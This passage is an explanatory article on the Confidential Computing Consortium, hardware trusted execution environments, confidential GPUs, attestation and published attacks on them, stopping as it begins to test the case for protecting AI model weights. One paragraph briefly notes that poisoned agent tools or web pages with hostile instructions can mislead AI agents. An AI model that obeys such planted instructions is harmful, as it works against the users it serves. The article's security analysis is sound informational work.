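# The Confidential Computing Consortium and hardware-based AI security

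## The consortium and what it means by confidential computing

The Confidential Computing Consortium is an industry body that promotes hardware for protecting data while a computer is working on it. Chip makers, cloud providers and software firms fund it, and it is part of the Linux Foundation, the non-profit organisation that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects. When it started in 2019, its members were mostly thinking of companies moving their computing onto rented servers. AI has since become the bigger selling point. A trained AI model is a very large file of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The model's users also type things into it that they would not show to a data-centre technician. In both cases, data has to be kept secret on a machine that belongs to somebody else.

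### Data in use

Security engineers distinguish between data at rest on a disk, data in transit across a network, and data in use, which is in a computer's memory and processor while a program works on it. Encrypting disks and network connections has been routine for years, but an ordinary program cannot add up a column of encrypted salaries until the machine decrypts them, and the decrypted figures stay in memory while the calculation runs. On a rented server, the cloud provider's hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) can read that memory. So can an administrator with enough access, or an intruder who has taken over the administrator's account.

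The consortium defines confidential computing as "the protection of data in use", achieved "by performing computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035*, its early 2026 submission to the US standards agency NIST, repeats that wording. Most of the terms in this definition narrow what counts as confidential computing.

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, protects code and data on a processor from the rest of the machine, including the operator's software. The consortium requires that outsiders be unable to read or change the data, or to change the code. Keeping the code secret, letting customers load their own programs and providing a way to recover after a suspected compromise are optional.

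"Hardware-based" means that the hardware itself must provide the isolation. Many servers have a security chip that records which software started up and signs a report about it, but they rely on an ordinary hypervisor to keep customers apart. That arrangement falls outside the definition because the hardware only does the reporting. Not everyone in the industry likes this requirement. At a conference in June 2026, according to a recap on the Confidential Computing Consortium's blog (2026), Matt Wilson of Amazon argued that every real system blends hardware and software, and that customers should demand proof that the software is sound. Amazon has a stake in the definition because its Nitro servers rely heavily on its own hypervisor.

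"Attested" means the hardware can produce a signed report of what it is and what it has loaded. A customer checks this report before trusting the hardware with secrets.

Disk encryption does not count as confidential computing because it protects data only at rest, and the unencrypted data goes into memory as soon as a program opens the file. A virtual machine with encrypted memory but no attestation comes much closer, but the consortium does not count it either. The processor may be keeping the hypervisor out, yet the customer has to trust the provider that the feature is switched on, that the chip is genuine and that nobody changed the software before it started. A dishonest provider could supply an ordinary virtual machine and the customer would see no difference.

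Homomorphic encryption also falls outside the definition, in this case because it protects data in use without special hardware. It is a family of mathematical schemes that let a server calculate directly on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer, which only the holder of the key can read. To keep the data secret, the customer has to trust the mathematics, the software that implements it and whoever holds the key, but not the server or its chip maker. The basic schemes do not prove that the server ran the right calculation, so the customer must still trust it for that. Calculations commonly run thousands of times slower than on plain data, encrypted values take up far more room, and programmers have to rewrite their software using the few operations the scheme supports.

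Secure multiparty computation spreads the secret among several participants instead. Suppose three hospitals want their total number of patients with a rare disease, but none will reveal its own count. A hospital with 40 patients splits the figure into random pieces that add up to it, say 13, 92 and −65, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The other hospitals do the same. Each then adds up the pieces it holds and publishes the result, and the three results sum to the total without exposing any single count. Addition takes little computation, but multiplication requires the participants to exchange messages, so a long calculation can spend most of its time waiting for the network. The participants must also trust that not too many of them will pool their pieces. Some protocols need an honest majority, while others protect each honest participant even if all the rest collude, but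 usually require more computation and communication.

A TEE's great advantage is that it runs ordinary programs at close to ordinary speed. The Linux Foundation's *New Study Finds Confidential Computing Emerging as a Strategic Imperative* (2025) accordingly presents confidential computing as the practical and scalable alternative to "more complex or resource-intensive methods". TEEs compare less well on trust, because users have to rely on the chip maker's design, firmware and signing keys, and on nobody with physical access having defeated them.

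The Confidential Computing Consortium (2020) said that joint analysis inside TEEs is often called "multi-party computing", a term readers could easily confuse with secure multi-party computation, which is a cryptographic method.

### One program or a whole virtual machine

Intel sells two versions of the idea. Software Guard Extensions (SGX) isolates a program, or part of one, in what Intel calls an enclave. Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) isolates a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. A virtual machine protected this way is generally called a confidential virtual machine. SEV-SNP does much the same on AMD's server processors. It encrypts each virtual machine's memory and stops the hypervisor from swapping or replaying memory pages undetected. Arm, whose processor designs are used in nearly all phones and a growing number of servers, has the Confidential Compute Architecture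 (CCA), which isolates virtual machines in "realms".

How much the customer has to trust depends on whether the hardware protects a single program, as Intel's SGX does, or a whole virtual machine, as its TDX does. The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. According to slides by Intel (2024), both technologies shut out the cloud provider's administrators, firmware and hypervisor. Under TDX, the guest operating system, its administrator and every application on it can still reach the data, while under SGX only the enclave can. However, someone has to adapt a program to run in an enclave, and a confidential virtual machine can run existing software largely unchanged.

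In October 2026 Intel announced that its coming Xeon platform, Diamond Rapids, will be the last with SGX, and that it will concentrate on TDX, which is more convenient to use. Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* and the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Welcome to the October 2026 Newsletter* (2026). *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026), from the French trade site LeMagIT, treats the decision as an implicit admission that AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies.

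Moving from SGX to confidential virtual machines does have a drawback. A confidential virtual machine starts from firmware, and in today's clouds the provider usually picks that firmware. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, pointed out in 2025 that users therefore cannot fully verify their trusted computing base. In 2026, Nathaniel McCallum of AMD showed the consortium's technical council one remedy, a packaging format that lets the customer supply the firmware and get the same measurement (the cryptographic hash that goes into an attestation report) on any compliant cloud. The demonstration used a boot program of about 12,000 lines, compared with 3.6 million for OVMF, the usual firmware.

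### From seven premier members to Alpha Compute

The Linux Foundation announced the plan for a consortium on 21 August 2019, in *New Cross-Industry Effort to Advance Computational Trust and Security*, and formally established it on 17 October. The foundation's *Confidential Computing Consortium Establishes Formation with Founding Members and Open Governance Structure* (2019) lists seven founding premier members: Alibaba, Arm, Google Cloud, Huawei, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat. Nine general members joined them: Baidu, ByteDance, decentriq, Fortanix, Kindite, Oasis Labs, Swisscom, Tencent and VMware.

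SGX was central to the consortium's early work. Intel contributed its SGX development kit. Microsoft contributed Open Enclave, a toolkit for writing a TEE program once and running it on several kinds of hardware, and Red Hat contributed Enarx, which had a similar aim. In the Linux Foundation's member comments (2019), Intel's Anand Pashupathy called the consortium's software critical to confidential computing built on open source and SGX. AMD and NVIDIA were not founders but had joined by mid-2020, among ten new members in five months that also included Accenture, according to TechRadar's *AMD and Nvidia agree on the need for this vital new technology*. NVIDIA later moved up to premier membership, and TikTok also became a premier member. Alpha Compute, the most recent premier member, joined in October 2026, and its chief executive, Brittany Kaiser, takes a seat on the board.

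### Who decides

Premier members do, for the most part. The charter, which forms part of the Linux Foundation's *Directed Fund Participation Agreement* and last changed in May 2025, gives each of them a vote on all three main bodies:

- The Governing Board approves the budget, sets policy and, together with the technical council, admits projects.
- The Technical Advisory Council coordinates the projects and recommends where money should go. It also writes most of the technical guidance.
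- The Outreach Committee runs publicity.

A premier seat in the Confidential Computing Consortium costs $60,000 a year, with an initial two-year commitment. General members pay between $5,000 and $30,000 a year depending on headcount, and together they elect one board member for every ten general members, up to four. Start-ups with fewer than 100 employees pay nothing for their first twelve months and can stand for the elected seats. Approved non-profits, open-source projects and government bodies can join free as associates. Every member must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which charges its own fees and has final authority over the consortium's money. Board decisions need a simple majority, while changes to the charter need two thirds and the foundation's consent.

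In June 2026 the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Leadership* page listed ten board members. Eight came from AMD, Google, Huawei, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and TikTok, and the general members had elected the other two, from Hushmesh and the chip designer Rivos. Of the seven founding premier members, Alibaba, Arm and Red Hat no longer had anyone on the board. Nelly Porter of Google chairs the board. NVIDIA employees serve as its vice chair and as chairs of the technical council (Dan Middleton, who will not stand again at the coming election) and the Outreach Committee (Laura Martinez). Mike Bursell, a co-founder of Enarx, runs the staff as executive director.

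Most of the companies with a premier vote sell this hardware or rent it out, so the consortium's general claims about the technology come from interested parties. This is normal for an industry consortium, and much of the consortium's technical work happens in the open, with public minutes and recordings.

### The projects

The consortium's software is easier to judge because anyone can read its code. The project statuses below are based on reviews the consortium published in its newsletters between January and October 2026.

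| Function | Project | What it does | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running programs in TEEs | Open Enclave SDK | Toolkit for writing one program for several kinds of TEE | Active, with a release every six months |
| | Gramine | Runs existing Linux programs inside SGX | In wide production use; the TDX version still needs funding to reach that stage |
| | Occlum | Runs Linux programs inside SGX | On the April project list; no review in the newsletters |
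| | Enarx | Runs the same WebAssembly program on SGX, SEV-SNP and other TEEs | Richard Zak maintains it; open to new collaborators |
| Attestation | Veraison | Components for services that check attestation reports | Active; asking for infrastructure, project management and mentoring |
| | Certifier Framework | One way of handling attestation across different makers' hardware | Active; reported to the council in August |
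| Virtual-machine services | COCONUT-SVSM | Gives a confidential virtual machine services, such as a virtual security chip, that the host cannot tamper with | Active, with monthly development releases and a wider remit |
| Data collaboration | ManaTEE | Lets analysts build code on synthetic data, then run it on the real data in a TEE | TikTok presented it as a case study in the spring |
| Arm devices | Islet | Brings Arm CCA to phones and other personal devices | No review in the newsletters |
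| AI deployment | dstack | Puts packaged applications, AI models included, into confidential virtual machines | The newest project and the most popular; activity on GitHub roughly doubled |
| RISC-V processors | Keystone | Framework for building TEEs on an open processor design | Emeritus: the council voted in 2026 to end its active life |

The consortium's portfolio still leans towards SGX, which Intel is retiring. Gramine and Occlum were both developed around it. Gramine's developers have reused much of their code to run programs under TDX, with less software inside the boundary than a normal confidential virtual machine needs, which gives the project a path beyond SGX. Mona Vij of Intel has asked the consortium to fund the rest of that work. The project that is growing is dstack, which added support for AMD's SEV-SNP, Amazon's Nitro and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs within a year, although Nitro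 is an imperfect fit for a strict reading of "hardware-based".

Confidential Containers, which runs packaged applications inside TEEs on the Kubernetes cluster system, is a project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), another Linux Foundation body. People often mistake it for a consortium project. The consortium recommends it, and several members build on it.

### Surveys, papers and other bodies

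The consortium's most quoted number, that 75% of organisations are "adopting" confidential computing, comes from a survey it commissioned from the market research firm IDC and published in December 2025. IDC questioned more than 600 IT leaders in 15 industries. Only 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production, and the other 57% were piloting or testing it. The consortium cited the 75% in its January 2026 newsletter without giving this split.

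The answers about obstacles are probably more informative, as a promoter has little reason to inflate them. About 84% of respondents named validating attestation as a challenge, more than named any other, and 75% named a shortage of skills. Without attestation, prospective users would have to rely on the provider's promise.

Much of the consortium's writing in 2026 addresses that gap. *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing*, a white paper from May, describes three stages of adoption. An organisation first switches on the hardware, then connects attestation to its own systems, then gives each workload its own identity and policy. The paper acknowledges that customers remain responsible for bugs in software inside the boundary. A series of blueprints covers particular set-ups, such as the "clean room" in which several companies analyse pooled data. The consortium also pays for some outside scrutiny.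 *$91,000 in Grants* announced two university awards of $45,500 each. One went to David Oswald and Qifan Wang at Durham University, who are investigating whether timing or power measurements can reveal details of users' prompts to an AI model running on protected GPUs.

The consortium's special interest group on workload identity contributes to a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and its Outreach Committee has been discussing common attestation terms with the Open Compute Project, which publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware. A newer group, under the Governing Board, deals with regulators. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Committees* page also lists a group on governance and compliance, whose members have published three patterns for running TEEs in regulated firms and have struggled to find enough volunteers.

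Some related work is easily mistaken for the consortium's. The Linux Foundation and the start-up OPAQUE jointly held the Confidential Computing Summit in San Francisco, the June conference where Wilson spoke, and the consortium was a sponsor. Sweden's data protection authority worked with Volvo, Ericsson and CanaryBit on its 2026 guidance, which accepts TEEs as a technical safeguard under European privacy law on certain conditions. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced TRACE under its own name, with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the research institute TII. TRACE is a specification for hardware-attested evidence about what AI agents have done.

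### The priorities for 2026 and the advice to NIST

In July 2026 the Governing Board set four priorities for the next few years: AI agents, digital sovereignty, regulators and standards bodies, and education, research and training. An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as calling software tools or spending money, with little or no human checking of each step. Digital sovereignty here means that a state, company or person controls data held on someone else's machines.

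The consortium had already made its case about agents in its response to NIST. It recommends running each agent inside an attested TEE and giving it a short-lived cryptographic identity derived from attestation, instead of a fixed password or key. A key service would release credentials only after checking the agent's attestation report, and two agents would check each other's code before sharing anything. The consortium also asks the US government to define a standard for "Confidential AI", under which the company providing the AI would be technically unable to see what its users send.

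The submission concedes several limitations. TEEs do not protect against all physical attacks. Existing protocols for combining attestation with encrypted connections vary in quality, and researchers have found attacks on several. Many security tools work by inspecting a program's memory, which TEEs are designed to prevent, so an organisation that moves its agents into TEEs needs new ways to monitor them.

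Elsewhere the consortium overstates how well TEEs protect AI agents. Agents often reach their tools through servers that follow a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and an attacker can "poison" a tool so that it misleads the agent. According to the submission, running those servers in attested TEEs prevents this. Doing so would stop the machine's operator from altering a tool after someone had approved it, but it wouldn't protect against a tool that was malicious when it was approved, or a legitimate tool that fetches a web page containing hostile instructions. Raghu Yeluri of Intel made much the same point at the June summit, saying that an agent can run exactly the right code and still go wrong because of what enters its context. Yeluri then drafted and edited the consortium's white paper on AI agents, which the technical council finished in October 2026.

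## Confidential GPUs, attestation and known attacks

Large AI models run mostly on GPUs, so a confidential virtual machine alone doesn't fully protect them. NVIDIA first built confidential computing into the Hopper generation of its data-centre GPUs, whose best-known chip is the H100. A confidential GPU needs a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor to configure it and send it data. For example, a company that wants to run its own model on a rented server with one H100 can store the weights encrypted and withhold the key until both the processor and the GPU have passed a check.

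### Releasing a key

The host's software copies the company's virtual-machine image into memory, and the CPU takes a hash of these initial contents. ANSSI points out in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the machine can load more code later without changing the hash. The usual remedy is for the first code, which the hash covers, to check the signature on whatever it loads next, and so on up to the application. The image is stored unencrypted on the provider's disk, so the company can't put the key inside it.

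The GPU starts up separately. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process by intercepting traffic between an H100 and its driver. A small security processor on the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before running it. In confidential mode, a firewall then blocks the host from accessing most of the GPU's memory and nearly all of its control registers.

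Next, NVIDIA's driver, running inside the confidential virtual machine, opens a secure session with the GPU using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for authenticating a hardware device and agreeing on encryption keys with it. The driver and GPU use one shared secret to derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. The GPU cannot access the virtual machine's private memory, so data must pass through a "staging buffer", an area of memory that the host can access. The driver encrypts each piece of data before placing it there, and the GPU collects and decrypts it.

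The CPU and GPU then each sign a report. NVIDIA burns a unique secret into every GPU at the factory, and the GPU derives a signing key from this secret and hashes of its firmware. The GPU's report contains 64 measurement records. The CPU's report gives the processor's model and firmware version, and the hash of the virtual machine's image. It also has a free field where the virtual machine can put the public half of a key pair it has just generated. Whoever checks the reports supplies a fresh random number, which stops an attacker from passing off an old report as new.

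The checker follows the signatures up to the chip makers' root certificates and queries NVIDIA's online service to see whether any of the GPU's certificates have been revoked. It downloads NVIDIA's signed list of acceptable measurements for that driver and firmware and compares them with the GPU's report. If any measurement doesn't match, the GPU fails the check. The company itself supplies the expected hash for the virtual machine.

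If everything matches, the company's key service encrypts the model's key so that only this virtual machine can open it. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU through the session. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once, at startup, so it adds no delay to individual requests. The reports therefore describe the machine as it was at startup.

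### Who does the checking

The IETF's Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) architecture defines standard terms for this exchange. The *attester* produces the evidence, the *verifier* judges it, and the *relying party* acts on the judgement. In the example, the attester is the virtual machine with its GPU, and the relying party is the key service. Because the verifier is separate, the key service doesn't have to parse every chip maker's report format. Its main job is then to apply policy, which Red Hat suggests might be looser for developers' test machines than for regular deployments.

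Veraison, one of the consortium's projects, supplies components for building a verifier. A service built with it takes in evidence, compares it with reference values and gives the relying party a result, but does not release the key itself. A consortium mentorship project mapped Veraison and two other open-source tools, Keylime and JANE, to the RATS model to see whether they used the same concepts.

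NVIDIA runs its own verifier, which checks both CPU and GPU evidence. It is convenient, but a customer who uses it relies on NVIDIA to make the chip, publish the expected measurements and check the evidence against them. With Veraison, the customer could at least do the checking itself. The choice can also matter legally. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's summary of Sweden's data protection guidance, an infrastructure provider is not a data controller if the customer keeps control of both the attestation function and the encryption keys.

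### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

NVIDIA's GPU generations differ mainly in how they protect data in transit. Both Hopper and its successor Blackwell encrypt data sent over PCIe, the connection between CPU and GPU, and pass it through staging buffers. Two newer standards should remove the need for these buffers. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) governs how a confidential virtual machine admits a device that has passed attestation, after which the device can access the virtual machine's private memory directly. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts the PCIe link itself. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication, with further support to follow.

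NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, matters for models too big for one chip. According to Gu and colleagues, Hopper leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed, so anyone able to tap the link could read it. Blackwell encrypts this traffic, and NVIDIA supports the encryption for up to eight GPUs working together.

The sources disagree about whether GPU memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, state that weights and data stay encrypted there, but they were measuring speed and assumed the security. Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory for the chip to work on them, and that the firewall keeps the host out. NVIDIA describes NVLink encryption and fused signing keys for Blackwell but does not claim that GPU memory is encrypted. It is safer to assume that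 the memory is isolated from the host but not encrypted. On the H100 this is less alarming than it sounds, because the memory is in the same package as the processor, and an attacker who opened the package to probe it would probably destroy the chip.

In October 2026 the Confidential Computing Consortium reported that NVIDIA had outlined expanded support for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, alongside a product called Confidential Bare Metal. The Consortium's summary did not specify which links or memory Rubin encrypts.

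### The cost in speed

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance with protection on. In its own table of 14 workloads, only two reach 98% of their unprotected throughput, and the other 12 lose between 2.3% and 7.5%. These losses are still small, but results from independent tests vary much more.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) both report tests of the H100. The table gives each loss as a share of normal throughput (the amount of text processed per second).

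| Test | Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 inference | 4–8%, less with bigger batches and longer inputs |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B, 16–64 requests at once | 34–39% |
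| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B, up to 32 requests at once | Under 1%; up to 6.5% for some input and output lengths |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, tuned | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, tuned | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |
| NVIDIA | B300s | Qwen3.5-397B, 4–256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |

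Wang and colleagues themselves report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide by the slower, confidential speed. They also found that users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first word of an answer, and that the larger model reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40.

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, traced most of the slowdown on a single GPU to software. Each time the CPU sends the GPU work, the encrypted command channel adds about 12 microseconds. In one test, the serving program did this roughly 185 times per step of text generation, which lengthened each step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Bundling the commands removes most of that delay. Copying each new word back to the CPU can also stall the GPU, but NVIDIA's patches largely fix this. With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink traffic still adds overhead, which accounts for all of the slowdown in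 training.

According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's recap of the June 2026 summit, the cost, performance and complexity penalties of confidential computing were on track to disappear within the year. The speed penalty has nearly disappeared for well-tuned inference on Blackwell, but companies that train models or run the standard software unpatched will still notice it.

### What a valid report proves

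A valid pair of reports shows that a genuine CPU and GPU were running firmware with the expected hashes, and that the virtual machine started from the expected image. This holds only while the signing keys stay secret. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) stresses that users must still trust some things that attestation doesn't verify. A hash identifies firmware but doesn't show whether it has a bug or a back door.

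This is a particular problem with NVIDIA's system because so much of it is closed. Gu and colleagues had to piece its design together from patents, talks, forum posts and their own experiments. They scanned the H100's control registers from the host and found that 99.78% of the fields returned zero in confidential mode, as they should if the firewall works. But 1,042 fields returned nonzero values, and NVIDIA has not published what most of the registers do.

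The researchers also found gaps in the traffic between CPU and GPU. The contents of commands were encrypted, but much of their metadata was not. A hostile host could follow the activity and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some commands. It could also learn something about the size of large transfers from how long they took. None of this exposed weights or prompts, but the software that moves those is closed, so the researchers could only infer how it protects them. They tested single H100s with drivers from the 550 and 570 series and reported everything to NVIDIA, so newer versions may behave differently.

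Publishing firmware, commissioning audits and using Caliptra would help. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed Caliptra together as an open-source design for a chip's root of trust, the small block that checks the first firmware and anchors the chip's identity. Outsiders can inspect the design, but they can't easily confirm that a finished chip matches it.

Confidential computing can leak data even when the firmware is sound. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t* describes TDXRay, a 2026 attack that reconstructed users' prompts word for word from a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX. A language model breaks text into fragments and looks each one up. The attackers worked out the words by watching which parts of the processor's cache these look-ups touched, without decrypting anything. Chip makers do not claim to stop every such side channel, so software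 developers have to provide much of the defence. The Durham researchers funded by the consortium are looking for similar leaks in confidential GPUs.

### Attacks on the memory bus

In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks that need physical access to a server. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. The prices in the table come from the researchers and from Keysight (2025), which compared WireTap with Battering RAM.

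| Attack | Researchers | Memory type and equipment cost | Protection broken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue | DDR4; up to about $1,000 | Intel SGX | Defeated confidentiality and attestation |
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham | DDR4; under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Gave access to protected memory and let the attacker corrupt or replay it |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue, Synkhronix | DDR5; under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Extracted attestation keys |

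Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* describes WireTap, an attack that intercepts data passing between processor and memory. Battering RAM interferes with that data. According to The Hacker News (2025), its interposer behaves normally at first, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. Intel and AMD had already issued fixes for BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the same team, but KU Leuven says Battering RAM shows that the underlying hardware remains exposed.

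TEE.fail matters most for AI because it works on the DDR5 memory in current servers. It exploits the fact that Intel and AMD's memory encryption always produces the same result for the same data at the same address, which lets an observer recognise repeats. The researchers took keys from machines that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. With those keys, SecurityWeek reports, an attacker can also undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation and run AI workloads without any protection, and the customer's attestation check would still pass.

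Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that TEE.fail also requires a compromised operating system kernel. That is a real obstacle for a burglar but much less of one for a cloud provider, which controls both the building and the host's software.

Neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix, according to SC Media. Their threat models exclude physical attacks, so the attacks do not breach the protections they promised. Customers could reasonably expect more, since ANSSI observes that commercial providers often present the technology as equal to running on one's own premises. Anyone with a stolen key can also sign false reports for machines anywhere, which would undermine proposals to verify a chip's location through attestation.

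### Connected to the wrong machine

A customer usually checks an attestation report while opening a connection secured by TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. This is called "attested TLS", and Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden has shown that it can fail even when the report is valid.

In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects the connection to a different machine. According to the IETF draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), the attacker needs control of the network and the attestation key of any one machine in the world. For example, if a hospital connects to a provider in Frankfurt, an attacker with the key from an old server on a workbench could reroute the connection to that server. The attestation report would have a valid signature and the expected software hash, so the hospital would send its records. The report doesn't identify whose machine it came from.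 *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* used formal analysis to find such attacks in Intel's RA-TLS protocol and in a draft standard, and the consortium's attestation group acknowledged them.

A relay attack uses a genuine report from an honest machine. The attacker connects to that machine, then reuses its evidence in a separate connection with the customer and reads what passes through. In January 2026, Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko of IBM and Jean-Marie Jacquet of the University of Namur told an IETF working group that every existing system that attests during TLS's opening exchange was vulnerable. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* lists its own product among the vulnerable systems, along with Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and a proof of concept by the consortium. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none stopped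 the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-33697, with a high severity rating.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replies that the hardware's root of trust is intact and only the method of binding reports to connections needs replacing. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, which sells an alternative. The argument seems right about relay attacks but is less convincing about diversion, which depends on a key having already leaked from the hardware.

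Two proposals from September 2026 approach the problem differently. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) ties the attestation to the state of the current connection and needs no changes to existing applications. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds proof of which organisation a machine belongs to, so the hospital could refuse the server on the workbench. This works only if the named organisation keeps physical attackers away from its machines, so it cannot help a customer who suspects the provider.

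### ANSSI's advice and the industry's replies

ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. This undercuts the technology's main selling point, which is shutting out the host's administrator. The agency accepts that no other hardware protection on the market addresses this attacker, but it finds that the technology has too many known vulnerabilities and is too hard to use safely. It also notes that none of the main platforms had been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products.

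ANSSI's advice depends on which attacker the customer is worried about. It recommends enabling confidential virtual machines to protect against other tenants on the same server, or as an extra layer of defence when the customer already trusts the provider. It advises customers who think the provider itself might attack to find another provider or use dedicated hardware in a controlled building. The agency is also sceptical of ready-made "confidential services", since the provider controls them and users cannot meaningfully attest them. It warns that bringing one's own encryption key does not help if the provider still handles the key.

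Unmitigated Risk accepts this record but interprets it more favourably. Researchers have published more than 50 attacks on TEEs since 2017, but before the technology existed, a compromised hypervisor was enough to read a customer's memory. An attacker now needs a side channel, an interposer or a broken root of trust, which makes the attack considerably harder. This is a good argument for most deployments, but it offers little reassurance to a customer whose data is valuable enough to attract a determined insider, as the weights of a leading AI model might be.

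AMD's Portable Machine Image, the packaging format that lets customers supply their own firmware, is the most direct technical response to ANSSI. In the demonstration to the Confidential Computing Consortium's technical council, a virtual machine using the format started in about 300 milliseconds. The large clouds would have to adopt the format before most customers could benefit, and it does not protect against interposers or side channels.

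The consortium's public replies have been less specific. In July 2026, the month the attested TLS findings reached the trade press, the Confidential Computing Consortium complained in *Welcome to the July 2026 Newsletter* (2026) that recent commentary had "mischaracterized" the technology, and pointed readers to an article on how its trust mechanisms work. The newsletter did not identify the commentary or the mistakes. A month earlier, a post on the consortium's blog had claimed that TEEs "make the underlying infrastructure irrelevant to the trust model", which is hard to reconcile with the TEE.fail attack.

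Its engineers have been more careful. In May the technical council discussed how trust in public clouds has become more complicated since the early days of SGX, when customers could largely leave the provider out of attestation. Evidence may now come from CPUs, GPUs, platform firmware and the provider's own components, and the council concluded that customers need clearer guidance on what they are still responsible for. It is also drafting a blueprint for attestation and key release that will cover the risk of replayed reports.

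## Protecting model weights and users' prompts

AI companies use confidential GPUs to keep a model's weights from whoever runs the machine, or from an intruder on it, and to keep users' prompts from the AI company itself. The same hardware serves both purposes. A company protecting its own weights can hold the keys and decide which code receives the keys. But its approval of the code doesn't prove to users that their prompts are hidden from the company.

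Some deployments need both protections at once. Google offers its Gemini models on customers' premises, running on Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing enabled. According to IT-Online, this keeps a customer's prompts and fine-tuning data private and protects the model from unauthorised access. A bank that installs Gemini this way operates the machine, so Google needs the hardware to keep the weights from the bank.

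### From OpenAI's proposal to Anthropic's design

In May 2024 OpenAI published *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, which called for six security measures. The first was trusted computing on AI accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that run models. OpenAI reasoned that keeping weights offline could not protect them in use, because a company must decrypt them and put them online to run a model. It wanted weights to stay encrypted until they reached the GPU, and each GPU to have its own cryptographic identity, so that only authorised chips could decrypt them. Users could also encrypt their prompts for the specific GPUs serving them. NVIDIA had only just begun to offer some of this. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* notes that extending confidential computing from CPUs to GPUs became possible only in 2023.

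Later that month the research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sorts defences into five security levels by the attacker they should withstand. Level 4 is for routine operations by leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 is for those agencies' highest-priority operations. Irregular, a security firm formerly called Pattern Labs, says the report strongly recommends confidential computing, when it is available, for models that need either level. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the report.

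*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, covers design principles and security risks for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. The design involves a model owner, a user with sensitive data and a cloud provider that hosts the service. The model runs in a TEE, where weights and prompts are unencrypted. The design doesn't require trusting the host's operating system or the cloud's administrators.

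Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* builds on the paper. The model owner encrypts the whole software package containing the model, and attestation has to be mutual, satisfying both the model owner and the data owner.

Even with attestation, somebody still has to read the software's code to confirm that it does not copy or leak the parties' data. Irregular therefore goes too far when it writes that attestation lets the parties confirm this and that none of them needs to trust another.

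### Testing the argument for weights

The argument for putting a valuable model on somebody else's GPUs rests on four premises:

1. Nobody decrypts the weights outside a TEE.
2. The key service gives keys only to approved code.
3. Approved code cannot send the weights out.
4. The hardware holds against the attackers the owner expects.

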